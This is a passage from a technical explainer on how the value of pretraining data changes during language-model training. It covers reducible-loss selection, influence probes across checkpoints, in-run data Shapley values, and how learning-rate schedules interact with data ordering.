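The simplest way to avoid text the model has already learnt is to choose the text with the highest loss. But random serial numbers also have a high loss, and it stays high however long the model trains. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022) derives a score that separates unlearnable text like this from text the model has yet to learn.

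Suppose a model has trained on data D, and the aim is to find the example z that would most reduce its loss on a held-out set H. Write L[z; D] for the loss on z after training on D, where loss means the total negative log probability. Bayes' rule gives the probability of z and H together in two ways:

**p(z | D) × p(H | D, z) = p(H | D) × p(z | D, H)**

Taking negative logarithms and rearranging gives

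**L[H; D] − L[H; D, z] = L[z; D] − L[z; D, H]**

The left side is how much training on z would lower the loss on the held-out set, which is what we want to know. The right side is how much training on the held-out set would lower the loss on z. So an example is useful to the extent that training on the held-out data would help the model predict it. Nothing in the held-out data helps to predict a random serial number, so learning the number won't help the model predict the held-out data.

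The identity holds for an ideal Bayesian learner, and computing its last term exactly would require a new model after every step. Mindermann and colleagues replace that term with the loss of a reference model trained once, on the held-out set alone. The result is the reducible loss, and the method that selects by it is called RHO-LOSS:

**reducible loss of z = L[z; current model] − L[z; reference model]**

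These shortcuts make the scores less accurate. In a test on handwritten digits, scores from a small, fixed reference model had a rank correlation of only 0.51 with those from the closest approximation to the exact rule that was practical to compute.

An invented example shows the difference between raw and reducible loss:

| | Website boilerplate | Physics explanation | Serial numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
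| Reference model's loss | 0.3 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| Current model's loss, early | 2.5 | 4.0 | 7.6 |
| Reducible loss, early | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Current model's loss, late | 0.5 | 3.2 | 7.5 |
| Reducible loss, late | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

At both checkpoints, the serial numbers rank first by raw loss and last by reducible loss. The physics explanation moves ahead of the boilerplate in the reducible-loss ranking once the model has learnt the boilerplate.

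The reference loss is fixed, so the ranking changes only because the current model learns. Noise has little value throughout training, but it makes raw loss a worse guide over time. As the model learns the rest of the text, noise makes up a growing share of what still has a high loss.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on image and small text classification tasks, where noise means wrong labels. They corrupted 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. A model trained on the highest-loss images ended with 28% accuracy, compared with 85% for random selection and 91% for reducible loss. Selecting by the reference loss alone, a static score, gave 62%. The current model's loss clearly helped here, but this static score is a weak one that favours whatever is easiest to predict. These models also trained on the same images many times, whereas most pretraining runs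 repeat text far less. The method also needs extra computation. *No Train No Gain* (2023) counts training the reference model, a pass over the whole training set to store the reference model's losses, and further passes to score each batch.

For language models, Lin and colleagues apply the same subtraction to single tokens and call the result excess loss. Their model reads the whole text but learns to predict only the tokens with the highest excess loss. This may not remove all the harm from noise, because wrong tokens also act as context for the tokens that follow, and their own loss doesn't measure that effect. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) replaced about 10% of the tokens in training text with random tokens or plausible but wrong words. A separate, clean model had an average loss of 17.4 on the random tokens and 6.6 on the plausible ones, yet both did similar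 damage.

Whether text counts as unlearnable also depends on the reference model. If a difficult proof has a loss of 5 under a small reference model, its reducible loss is zero once the current model reaches 5, even if a large model could get down to 2. If text that the selector treated as noise became predictable in a longer run or a larger model, the selector would have misclassified difficult text as noise. The tokens whose loss stayed high in TinyLlama could be either difficult or noisy.

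### Learning in stages

In the examples so far, a text's value has risen or fallen fairly smoothly as the model improved. Lee and colleagues argue that value can also change abruptly when a network reorganizes what it has learnt. In their small network, training on "dog" at first helped it learn "sparrow" and later hindered it.

One account starts from a checkpoint and many slightly altered copies of it that still fit the training data. If the copies that do better on "dog" also tend to do better on "sparrow", the two losses have a positive covariance, and training on one example should improve the model on the other. If those copies tend to do worse on "sparrow", the covariance is negative, and training on one example should make the model worse on the other.

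Now suppose the network is switching from an old solution to a new one, and a share π of the copies already uses the new one. Let d₁ and d₂ be the changes in average loss on the two examples when a copy switches. Then

**covariance = average covariance within the solutions + π(1 − π) × d₁ × d₂**

The last term is zero before and after the switch and largest in magnitude halfway through, when π is one half. Suppose the covariance within each solution is 0.2, and the new solution lowers the loss on one example by 2 but raises it on the other by 1. Halfway through, the last term is 0.25 × (−2) × 1 = −0.5, and the total is −0.3. The examples therefore help each other before the switch, interfere during it, and help each other again afterwards. If the covariance within the new solution differs from that within the old one, the change can be permanent. The temporary change should be largest for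 the examples on which the old and new solutions differ most.

The formula is a standard identity, but the copies come from an idealized random process, while real training follows a single path. Lee and colleagues consider this the main gap in their theory, which makes the experiments more important.

Their small network had 50 hidden units and learnt 15 features of eight living things. Besides the retraining experiments, they removed "dog" for only 100 epochs at different points in a 10,000-epoch run. Removing it at around epoch 3,000 harmed the learning of "cat" most, while removing it helped most at around epoch 6,000, when the network was learning to tell the two apart. For "sparrow", the critical period came earlier, because the network separates birds from mammals before it separates cats from dogs.

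Lee and colleagues then measured influence between kinds of tokens in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. One kind was the induction pattern, in which a pair of tokens appears again later in the same text, so a model can predict the second token by looking back. Influence among these tokens grew for some 30,000 steps, starting at about step 128, and then weakened. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training but soon began to interfere. When the researchers separated the brackets by shape, however, they found that opening and closing square brackets could help each other later in training, and so could curly ones. The average for a broad class can evidently hide opposite effects within it.

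The best evidence that timing matters comes from a transformer with 3 million parameters. In separate runs with the same starting parameters and data order, Lee and colleagues quadrupled the weight of induction tokens for 500 steps at different times. Without extra weight, the model's ability to copy repeated patterns peaked at about step 9,000. Extra weight in the earliest windows delayed this ability or prevented it from forming properly, while extra weight between steps 2,000 and 2,500 made little difference. Extra weight starting at step 4,000 or 5,000 made the ability develop much sooner. However, Lee and colleagues measured the effect on one internal mechanism, not on the loss on a broad target set.

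A change in the sign of an example's influence always matters for the ranking, because a harmful example should rank below a useless one. But a developer selects whole documents for a target set that covers many abilities, and a document that interferes with one ability may help with another at the same time. Abrupt changes between pairs of tokens could therefore largely average out. These models are also tiny, and the ability to copy patterns forms within the first few thousand steps, while a large run has hundreds of thousands. The case for stages would be weaker if influence in larger models changed only gradually, or if extra weight on the same data had the same effect no matter when in training it was applied.

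If the sign changes persist for whole documents, they are a problem for scores that add up an example's effects over a whole run. Lee and colleagues note that help at one stage and harm at another could cancel out. A document could then score close to zero even though it would have been well worth including at the right time.

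## What do measurements across checkpoints show?

Researchers can test whether a document's value changes during training by scoring the same documents with several checkpoints of one model and comparing the rankings. Two teams have done this with models of about a billion parameters, about 300 times larger than the transformer in which Lee and colleagues found that timing mattered. Others have added up each example's contributions during a run, or assessed the examples retrospectively using the finished model.

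### Probing documents one at a time

Yu, Das and Xiong (2024), in *MATES*, measured the one-step value directly. They loaded a checkpoint, trained it for one step on a single document and recorded how much the loss fell on 1,024 items from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. They then restored the checkpoint and repeated this with the next document. They trained a small predictor on these measurements and used it to choose the text for the next stage of the run. Their models had 410 million and 1 billion parameters and trained on 25 billion tokens of C4 in 50,000 steps.

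Yu and colleagues compared probes from different steps of the larger model and concluded that the most useful data kept changing. They give four examples, ranked among 80,000 documents, with 0 as the best rank:

| Document | Rank near the top | Rank at another checkpoint | Position in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog story about David and Jonathan | 0 at step 10,000 | 6,376 at step 20,000 | top 8% |
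| Wikipedia page on a football player | 1 at step 20,000 | 22,998 at step 30,000 | top 29% |
| Text on critical thinking in education | 3 at step 30,000 | 452 at step 40,000 | top 0.6% |
| Page on forklift training | 1 at step 40,000 | 5,954 at step 10,000 | top 7.4% |

These changes look less dramatic in the last column. MATES trains on a fifth of the available text, and if it simply kept the top-scoring fifth, only the football page would have dropped out. These documents also stand out because each had almost the highest score at one checkpoint. A document at the very top of a noisy ranking is usually there partly by luck, so it tends to rank lower in any other measurement even if its real value hasn't changed.

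Xing, Xie and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of probe in *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection for Code Large Language Models* and reported correlations for a large sample. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of code, with a constant learning rate for most of the run. They then probed 20,000 samples of code and related text that the model had not seen, 2,000 in each of ten languages. The target was the average loss on problems and reference solutions from seven sets of programming tasks.

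| Checkpoints compared (billions of training tokens) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 20 and 40 | 0.56 |
| 20 and 60 | 0.37 |
| 20 and 80 | 0.29 |
| 20 and 100 | 0.26 |
| 60 and 80 | 0.60 |
| 80 and 100 | 0.69 |

The scores carry some information about how useful a sample is for training. When Xing and colleagues continued training the final checkpoint on either the top or the bottom half of the samples, the top half gave better results on most tasks.

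They also conclude that the ranking stabilizes late in training, but the intervals they compare aren't quite equivalent. The number of tokens the model has trained on doubles between 20 and 40 billion, but grows by only a quarter between 80 and 100 billion.

If the scores followed a bell curve at both checkpoints, a correlation of 0.69 would mean that about 56% of the samples in the top fifth at one checkpoint were also in the top fifth at the other. A correlation of 0.26 would mean about 31%, compared with 20% by chance. The real overlap could be larger, because Xing and colleagues found that extreme scores were more stable than average ones. Of the samples that scored below the mean at 20 billion tokens, 69% also scored below it at 100 billion. For samples at least half a standard deviation below the mean, the figure was at least 79%. Scores above the mean were less consistent, which suggests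 that a fixed score is better at finding text to discard than at finding the best text to keep.

### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Noisy probes would disagree even if no document's value had changed. The standard formula for this effect is

**observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)**

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets of scores, meaning the correlation between two independent measurements at the same checkpoint. If both are 0.5, the scores from the two checkpoints will have a correlation of only 0.5 even if the true values haven't changed.

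The difference between noise and drift matters to developers because re-scoring only helps with drift. Selection with a noisy probe is poor whether the scores are new or old. If old and new scores are equally noisy, the share of the new scores' benefit that developers get by selecting with the old ones is roughly the correlation between the documents' true values at the two checkpoints.

Noise in a probe's results comes from the choice of target items and from accidental features of the checkpoint, since parameters keep fluctuating from step to step while the learning rate is high. Repeating the probe with the same document, checkpoint and target items would not reveal this noise, because the result should be almost the same every time. Researchers could measure it by comparing results from two random halves of the target items, or from checkpoints a few hundred steps apart. Neither team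 reports such a measurement alongside its correlations.

Yu and colleagues came closest to a reliability test when they checked the scores using larger batches. They took a single training step on each of 80,000 random batches of 16 documents, then used regression to estimate each document's contribution. They report that these estimates agreed with the single-document scores as long as both came from the same model state. This makes it unlikely that the probes mostly measure some quirk of training on one document. But both sets of scores share the accidental features of that checkpoint and any error from the choice of target items.

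The results of Xing and colleagues are better evidence of drift because the correlation keeps falling as the checkpoints get further apart. Noise of a constant size would lower every correlation by the same factor, so it could not explain why the correlation with the earliest checkpoint falls from 0.56 to 0.26.

The reported correlations also limit how much noise there can be. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the 0.69 between the last two checkpoints means that √(R₁ × R₂) is at least 0.69 for that pair. If the probes at 20 billion tokens were just as reliable, the true correlation between 20 and 100 billion is at most 0.26 / 0.69, or 0.38. The early probes may have been noisier, but the 0.56 between 20 and 40 billion tokens limits how much. With the most noise that both figures allow, the true correlation between 20 and 100 billion is about 0.67. If errors at different checkpoints are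 independent, as these calculations assume, drift is real in this run, but its size is very uncertain.

Some of the other results suggest that scores for single tasks are very noisy. At the final checkpoint, the three versions of HumanEval, which pose the same problems in Python, Java and C++, had correlations above 0.50 with one another. But the Python version had no notable correlation with MBPP, another set of basic Python problems, and DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, had negative correlations with the HumanEval versions, down to −0.38. Xing and colleagues conclude that the most useful data depend on the task. It would be odd, though, if tests as similar as MBPP and the Python version of HumanEval really benefited from unrelated training data, and each score is based on at most 200 problems. Whatever the reason, changing the target altered the ranking at least as much as 80 billion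 tokens of training did.

Researchers who study attribution in other settings treat such noise as routine. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) separates the randomness of training from that of the scoring method, and describes averaging several independent sets of scores as common practice. *f-INE* (2025) scored the same examples in three training runs with different random seeds. Its scores varied 64% less, relative to their size, than those of LESS, an earlier method, so the choice of method can greatly affect how stable the scores are.

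*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) measured how stable the scores for training tasks were across seeds and checkpoints in models that make predictions from tables. For three gradient-based methods, stability ranged from 0.78 to 0.85 for single tasks and from 0.84 to 0.91 for tasks grouped by the process that generated them. If probes of language models were about as reliable, noise would explain only a small part of a fall to 0.26. But models of tables are a distant comparison. The gain from grouping suggests that results about kinds of text are more trustworthy than results about single documents.

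### Predictors that nobody refreshes

Yu and colleagues also tested what happens when the small predictor stays fixed. They fitted one predictor to probes of a checkpoint at step 10,000 and another to probes at step 50,000, both from a model trained on random data. The rank correlation between the fixed predictors' predictions and the current influence at each checkpoint was always below 0.5. For a predictor refreshed every 10,000 steps, the correlation rose during training and reached about 0.7 at step 40,000.

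Even a fresh predictor is imperfect, so the fixed predictors should be compared with 0.7, not 1. On these figures, a fixed predictor would achieve at most about 70% of the benefit of a refreshed one at step 40,000. This disadvantage is much smaller than a correlation below 0.5 suggests by itself.

Part of the gap may come from the refreshed predictor's additional training rather than from drift. The refreshed predictor starts each round from its previous version, so by step 40,000 it has trained on 140,000 probe results. Yu and colleagues found that a predictor continued from the previous round needs less than half as many new probes as one trained from scratch. A fixed predictor trained on the same total number of probes might therefore do better too.

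The two models had also trained on different data. In a MATES run, the model trains on random text for the first 10,000 steps and on selected text after that. The predictor from step 10,000 is close to what a developer would have after scoring once and stopping. The step-50,000 predictor comes from a model that had seen only random text, so it might have predicted poorly even if values depended only on what a model had learnt and not on the training stage. Selection can also cause drift on its own, just as training on example A lowered its value in the two-parameter model. Xing and colleagues avoid this problem because their model trained on randomly chosen code throughout.

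Data chosen by the fixed predictors also led to notably lower accuracy on downstream tasks, especially early in training. Outdated scores can explain this for the predictor from step 50,000, but they don't explain it well for the one from step 10,000, which was most up to date just after that step. A cleaner test would fit both predictors to the same number of probes from the same run, then refresh only one.

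### Progress towards the final parameters

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, avoid choosing a target set. They count an update as useful if it brings the parameters closer to where the run eventually ended. If θ is the current list of parameters, θ_final the final one and Δ the update from a batch, the batch's contribution is the drop in squared distance:

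**‖θ_final − θ‖² − ‖θ_final − θ − Δ‖² = 2 Δ · (θ_final − θ) − ‖Δ‖²**

The first term on the right is large when the update points towards the final parameters, and the second is a penalty for long steps. To divide this among the examples in the batch, write Δ_k for the part of the update that comes from example k. Its contribution is

**2 Δ_k · (θ_final − θ) − Δ_k · Δ**

These contributions add up to the batch's contribution. Nishida and colleagues call an example with a negative contribution an opponent, because its update moves the model away from the final parameters.

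Calculating exact contributions requires the parameters at every step, but public checkpoints are usually 1,000 steps apart. The paper therefore treats each example as if the model had seen it at the interval's first checkpoint, and replaces Δ with the total change in parameters between that checkpoint and the next. It tests this approximation by retraining a 70-million-parameter model over three intervals and saving the parameters at every step. The approximate contributions had a correlation of 0.62 with the exact ones in an early interval, 0.81 in a middle one and 0.95 in a late one. Findings about early training are therefore the least certain, and nobody has checked the approximation on the larger models.

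The study applied the method to 18 configurations from two families of public models, Pythia and PolyPythia. Six are Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources. The other twelve are PolyPythia runs with 160 or 410 million parameters that differ in their random starting parameters, data order or both.

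The main results are for a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The average contribution of its training examples peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000. Opponents made up about 1% of examples or less for most of the time before step 70,000. Their share was about 6% around step 90,000 and 8–10% near the end. To compare kinds of text, Nishida and colleagues sampled 100 examples from each of 26 subject areas in every interval. In the first half of training, science and computing texts were common among the lowest-scoring 5%. Later, their share of this group fell and literature's share rose, while science and technology texts became more common among the highest-scoring 5%.

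They found a different pattern for difficulty, which they measured by each text's perplexity under the final 12-billion-parameter model. The most difficult fifth of the examples accounted for about 20% of the contribution early in training, 25% in the middle and roughly 20% at the end. This doesn't fit a simple progression from easy to hard text.

Nishida and colleagues describe the crossover from literature to science as broadly consistent. For the lowest-scoring examples, it appeared in all four Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters. In models with 70 or 160 million parameters, however, which make up 11 of the 18 configurations, the share of science and technology among the lowest-scoring examples rose towards the end of training. For the highest-scoring examples, no single trend held across all six Pythia sizes. Nishida and colleagues suggest that small models go through the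 same phases more slowly, so training ends before the crossover. Training a small model for much longer could test this.

The pattern at least recurs across training runs. At 160 million parameters, it was nearly the same with different initial weights and changed only a little with different data orders. At 410 million, one of the three PolyPythia runs looked quite different, but its training had failed.

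Nishida and colleagues also recomputed the scores in five intervals of the 1.4-billion-parameter run, using earlier checkpoints in place of the final one. With step 140,000 as the endpoint, the rankings hardly changed, and their average rank correlation with the original scores was 0.997. The average correlation fell to 0.57 with step 120,000, −0.17 with step 70,000, and −0.55 with step 30,000.

Geometry probably explains most of this. If an interval comes after the chosen endpoint, the direction towards that endpoint points backwards, so the ranking should roughly reverse. Of the five intervals, four come after step 30,000, three after step 70,000 and one after step 120,000. If the rankings agreed perfectly for intervals before the endpoint and reversed perfectly for those after it, the averages for these three endpoints would be −0.6, −0.2 and 0.6, almost exactly what Nishida and colleagues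 found. The scores may therefore depend fairly little on which endpoint is chosen, as long as it lies ahead of the interval.

A more serious objection is that distance to the final parameters does not measure ability. Suppose the loss is ½(a − 4)² + 50(b − 1)², and the model starts at a = 0, b = 0. Increasing a by 1 lowers the squared distance to the best parameters from 17 to 10 and the loss from 58 to 54.5. Increasing b by 1 instead lowers the squared distance only to 16, but lowers the loss to 8. A ranking by distance would put the change in a first, even though the change in b reduces the loss about fourteen times as much.

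The final parameters also reflect whichever data came later. Near the end of a run, the remaining change in the parameters is small and depends on relatively few batches. A document can then be an opponent because its update points in a different direction from the net effect of the text still to come, even if the document isn't bad. That could explain part of the rise in opponents.

For comparison, Nishida and colleagues also measured ordinary influence, scoring the same examples by how well their gradients matched the gradient of the loss on held-out text from one of four subject areas. With science as the target, science texts were heavily overrepresented among the top-scoring examples early in training, but less so later. Overall, these scores did not consistently show the crossover. This evidence therefore gives no reason to save science texts for later if the aim is to predict science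 text well.

### Credit added up during one run

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, kept a target set but recorded each example's value at the step where the model used it. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a group's result among its members by giving each one its average effect when added to every possible group of the others. Ghorbani and Zou had already applied it to training data, but their version requires retraining the model on many subsets. In-Run Data Shapley divides the change in target loss at each step among the examples in that batch, then adds up each example's shares over the run.

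No retraining is necessary, because for small steps the average has a simple formula. Write L for the target loss, ℓ(z) for the loss on example z, η for the learning rate and H for the curvature of the target loss. Then

**value of z at one step ≈ η ⟨∇L, ∇ℓ(z)⟩ − ½ η² ⟨∇ℓ(z), H × (sum of the batch's gradients)⟩**

The first part is the one-step value under plain gradient descent. The second corrects for overlap with the rest of the batch. In the two-parameter model, if the batch contains two copies of A at (0, 0), each copy's share is 1.6 − 0.16 = 1.44. The two shares add up to 2.88, which equals the fall in loss. With exact values, the shares over a run add up to the total fall in target loss.

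Wang and colleagues used this to track the value of different sources in the Pile for a mathematical target. Papers from ArXiv, an archive rich in mathematics, accounted for a far larger share of the total value than of the text. Nishida and colleagues, summarizing this work, also name the code-sharing site GitHub as a source with disproportionately high value. The value of general web pages was positive for the first few steps, then negative, and finally close to zero. The sources' shares of the total value changed rapidly at first and then stabilized.

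The change of sign in the average value of web pages is more informative than its later approach to zero. The published version of *Data Shapley in One Training Run* notes that average values shrank towards zero for data in general, as expected when a model's loss levels off. Some of the later stability may also come from the calculation, because the method adds up values over time. If the reported shares are cumulative, each new step changes them less than the one before.

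This experiment also covers a very short period of training. The model was GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and each batch contained 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The results cover only the first 10,000 of 500,000 steps, or about 164 million tokens. A Pythia model is trained on that much text in its first 78 steps. The learning rate was still rising for the first 2,000 steps. The target seems to have been a single passage of mathematics. The experiment shows that web pages can quickly stop helping with a narrow target, but it provides little evidence about the other 98% of the run.

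Wang and colleagues also used the summed values as a static filter. They trained GPT-2 for 20,000 steps, removed the 16% of examples with negative totals, and trained a new model on the rest. The new model reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps. Some of the removed texts were blank or contained only long strings of digits. Values from one run were therefore useful in another run that started from scratch, which agrees with Xing and colleagues' finding that clearly harmful text tends to stay harmful.

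### Do the studies agree?

Several results suggest that rankings change less as training goes on. Xing and colleagues found higher correlations between later checkpoints, and Wang and colleagues found that the shares of different sources stabilized. Yu and colleagues refreshed their predictor more often between steps 40,000 and 50,000 of the 410-million-parameter run, but this did not raise average accuracy, which was 45.8% with the usual interval of 10,000 steps, 45.7% with 5,000 and 45.6% with 2,500. If this holds in general, re-scoring is most useful early in training and can become less frequent later.

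The studies also seem to agree that general or narrative text does well early and specialized text does well later, but they place this shift at very different times. Wang and colleagues find it within the first 164 million tokens. The MATES table covers roughly 5 to 21 billion tokens, using four hand-picked documents. Nishida and colleagues find a crossover around the middle of a 300-billion-token run, but their small models, which are closest in size to GPT-2, don't show it among the lowest-scoring examples. These could easily be different effects that fit the same description.

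Wang and colleagues and Nishida and colleagues also share a technical weakness. They score examples as if the models had been trained with plain gradient descent, although the actual training used adaptive optimizers of the Adam family. The correlation of 0.95 between Nishida and colleagues' approximate and exact contributions doesn't address this, because the exact contributions are calculated under the same assumption.

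In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting error in small models. Within a single run, values based on plain gradient descent had a correlation of 0.84 with the actual effects of Adam's steps, compared with more than 0.99 for a formula that accounts for Adam. The 0.84 is a better measure of the error from using the wrong formula than the 0.11 they emphasize, which compares scores from two separate runs, one with each optimizer, and so also includes real differences between the two models. Even an error of that size could distort trends over time, because Adam's rescaling of each parameter changes during training. Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by taking a real Adam step for each probe.

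None of these measurements shows that changing the data at the right moment produces a better model. Nishida and colleagues say that showing this would require experiments that alter the data mixture. Some of the measured changes may also be partly due to the learning rate. It was constant while Yu and colleagues probed their models and for most of Xing and colleagues' run, so it can hardly explain the drift they found. In the Pythia runs, however, it was already falling when the share of opponents rose, so the change in which texts scored highest could be partly an effect of the learning-rate schedule.

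## How much of the shift comes from the learning rate?

A document can matter more at one step of training than at another, even if the model would benefit from the same kinds of data throughout. Most schedules lower the learning rate towards the end, so the same text changes the parameters less at the end than in the middle. Later updates also partly overwrite what the model learnt from early text. Both effects come from the optimizer's settings and apply to every document the model sees at a given step.

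### The weight of each step in the final parameters

AdamW combines each update with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero. Write θ_t for the parameters after step t, η_t for the learning rate at that step, λ for the strength of the weight decay and u_t for the rescaled average of recent gradients. Then

**θ_t = (1 − η_t λ) θ_{t−1} − η_t u_t**

Step i adds −η_i u_i to the parameters, and every later step j multiplies this contribution by 1 − η_j λ. What remains of it after T steps is −u_i / λ times a weight, which Bergsma and colleagues write as

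**c_i = η_i λ × (1 − η_{i+1} λ) × … × (1 − η_T λ)**

The final parameters are a weighted average of the starting parameters and the terms −u_i / λ, and the weights add up to one.

Take an invented run of five steps. In one version, ηλ is 0.2 throughout. In the other, it falls over the last two steps.

| Step | ηλ, constant | Weight | ηλ, decaying | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
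| 2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The last step has the most weight when the learning rate is constant, but with decay the third step has the most, almost nine times as much as the last. Decay makes the late updates smaller and also reduces how much the late steps shrink the earlier updates.

In real runs, updates shrink much more slowly. With a learning rate of 0.0005 and a weight decay of 0.1, an update is still 37% of its original size after 20,000 steps.

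These weights reflect only the size of each update. Later gradients depend on the current parameters, so they can cancel an earlier update or make it redundant even without weight decay. In the two-parameter model, which has no weight decay, each later step on A removes a tenth of an earlier step's effect. A step's weight is therefore a rough guide to its influence on the finished model.

### How well the finished model predicts old batches

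Bergsma and colleagues also measured the effect of timing directly. They took a finished model and computed its loss on each of its own training batches, in the order in which it had trained on them. With B_t for the batch at step t and θ_T for the final parameters, the training re-evaluation curve is

**L_re(t) = loss on B_t under θ_T, for t = 1, …, T**

The batches are random samples from one distribution, so none is systematically easier than another. If the model retained them all equally well, the curve would be flat apart from noise. But the finished model predicts the early batches about as well as unseen text, and predicts batches from some later part of the run better.

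The optimizer's settings largely determine where that part lies. Bergsma and colleagues computed about 600 curves for models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters. They changed the learning rate, the weight decay or the batch size, and the curves had very similar shapes whenever 1/(ηλ) was the same fraction of the total number of steps. They could also predict the shape before training. Writing t for the fraction of training completed and c(t) for the weight at that point, rescaled to a common range, they use

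**predicted curve = 1 − √c(t) × t^m**

The factor t^m reduces the contribution of early steps more than the weights alone would, because the best parameters for an early batch shift as the rest of the model changes. The rule for m was fitted on the 111-million-parameter models, and the curves it predicted had a correlation of about 0.98 with the measured ones, even at 3.3 billion parameters.

A low loss on an old batch could mean only that the model has memorized that text. Bergsma and colleagues therefore tested whether the low point of the curve is also a good place to put useful data. They trained models with 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens each. In every run, 45 billion tokens came from a general mixture without the GitHub code, and 5 billion came from a mixture in which GitHub code made up 30%. For each learning-rate schedule, they trained ten models, each with the code mixture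 in a different tenth of training. They then measured the loss on held-out text from the code mixture.

In all three schedules tested, the best tenth of training for the code was the one where the curve was lowest. In one schedule, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training. The best place for the code was before the drop, although the ordinary training loss fell fastest after it, so a developer who relied on the training loss would have placed the code too late. When the learning rate fell linearly to zero, the curve reached its lowest point slightly before the end of training and then rose.

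All thirty runs used the same data and target, so a difference in content can't explain why the best position moved with the schedule. However, the test covers only one kind of useful data. The curve is also informative only within one set of optimizer settings, because a lower curve under different settings did not reliably mean a better model.

The effect was also small in a test on a larger model. Bergsma and colleagues took a 3.9-billion-parameter model that had been trained on 900 billion tokens and trained it on another 18 billion. They inserted 1.3 billion tokens of a mixture with extra mathematics either halfway through this continuation or at the end. Inserting it halfway was better at all three peak learning rates they tried, but at the highest rate the model still ended up worse at predicting mathematics than before the continuation.

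The same reasoning may explain a puzzling result from Llama 3. Meta finished training two of the models on the training questions from GSM8K and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems. The 8-billion-parameter model improved strongly on GSM8K's test questions, but the 405-billion-parameter model did not improve. Bergsma and colleagues point out that this last phase lasted only 40 million tokens for the larger model. With 16 million tokens in a batch, that is about three steps, and the learning rate was falling from 0.0000008 to zero. Adam-type optimizers usually move a parameter by no more than about the learning rate in one step, so three steps could hardly change the model. A model of that size may also have had little left to learn from school mathematics. We can't determine from this experiment whether that was so, because the learning rate was too low for the questions to help in either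 case.

### Saving the best data for last

Many developers put their best text at the end of training, when the learning rate is usually at its lowest. In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, ordering the documents by DCLM classifier score without discarding any. They measured loss on a held-out, high-scoring part of the same corpus.

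With a constant learning rate, sorting documents from lowest to highest score gave a much lower loss than random order. Most of this advantage disappeared when the rate was constant at first and then decayed to almost zero. Under a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually over the whole run, random order was better. Luo and colleagues then varied how long the decay lasted, from none to 37% of training, and how low the rate went. Sorting helped less when the decay was longer or the final rate was lower.

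Even the result with a constant learning rate doesn't show that good text became more useful as the model learned. The target consisted of high-scoring documents, so the sorted run ended on text that resembled it. Recent updates have had little time to fade, which favours this order at any stage of learning. In the reverse order, the loss on the target tended to rise during training.

Luo and colleagues describe each update as a mixture of signal, the direction that reliably improves the model, and noise from the particular batch. Lowering the learning rate reduces both. They tried two ways to suppress the noise without losing so much of the signal. One was a milder decay. For sorted data the best final rate was about a third of the peak, while for random order it was close to zero. With each order at its own best rate, sorting gave the better result on benchmarks. The other was to keep the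 rate constant and average the parameters of the last six checkpoints, which cancels some of the noise. These are the average accuracies on eight benchmarks, in per cent:

| Learning rate | Random order | Ascending quality |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine decay | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| Constant, then decay | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Constant, with averaged checkpoints | 49.94 | 50.95 |

The benchmarks are less conclusive than the losses. Under cosine decay, sorting raised average accuracy by 0.6 points even though it made the loss worse, so a gap of half a point may be mostly chance. The best result in the table is only 0.39 points above the best random-order result. Luo and colleagues got a larger gain, 1.64 points, by combining averaging with a milder decay in runs that moved from ordinary web text to better text. The steady trend across decay lengths and final rates is better evidence for their explanation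 than any single score.

In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the video company Bilibili describe a similar interaction, which they found while developing a model with 1.9 billion parameters. Raising the share of curated text over the last tenth of training helped when the learning rate stayed constant until that point and then decayed. Under a cosine schedule, the same change made the result slightly worse. If both schedules end at a tenth of the peak rate and the short decay is linear, the learning rate over that last tenth averages 55% of its peak under the short decay and about 11% under the cosine schedule.

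### The same data in a different order

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports the most thorough test of this interaction, with more than 250 runs. Each run continued from a model trained on web text and used the same total number of tokens, with the same number from FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. Only the timing of the mathematics and the learning rate varied. The goal was to lower the loss on held-out FineMath text.

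One set of runs used a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. It had 3 billion parameters in total, and had trained on 40 billion tokens before continuing for another 4 billion, a quarter of them mathematics. The final losses were:

| Learning rate | All the mathematics in the last quarter | Mathematics spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.618 | 1.637 |
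| Decaying throughout | 1.734 | 1.635 |

With a constant rate, it was better to save the mathematics for the end. With decay, this was much worse than spreading it out. The gaps are well above the noise. For six configurations, the researchers repeated the continuation twice with different examples or a different order, and no three losses differed by more than 0.0045. (The repeats all started from the same pretrained model, so they don't show how much the results would vary between pretraining runs.)

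Results from an ordinary model with 630 million parameters help to show why the order matters. It trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and then on 21 billion more, of which 10% were mathematics. The learning rate fell linearly to 2% of its peak over the whole continuation, so the average rate for the mathematics follows from when it arrived:

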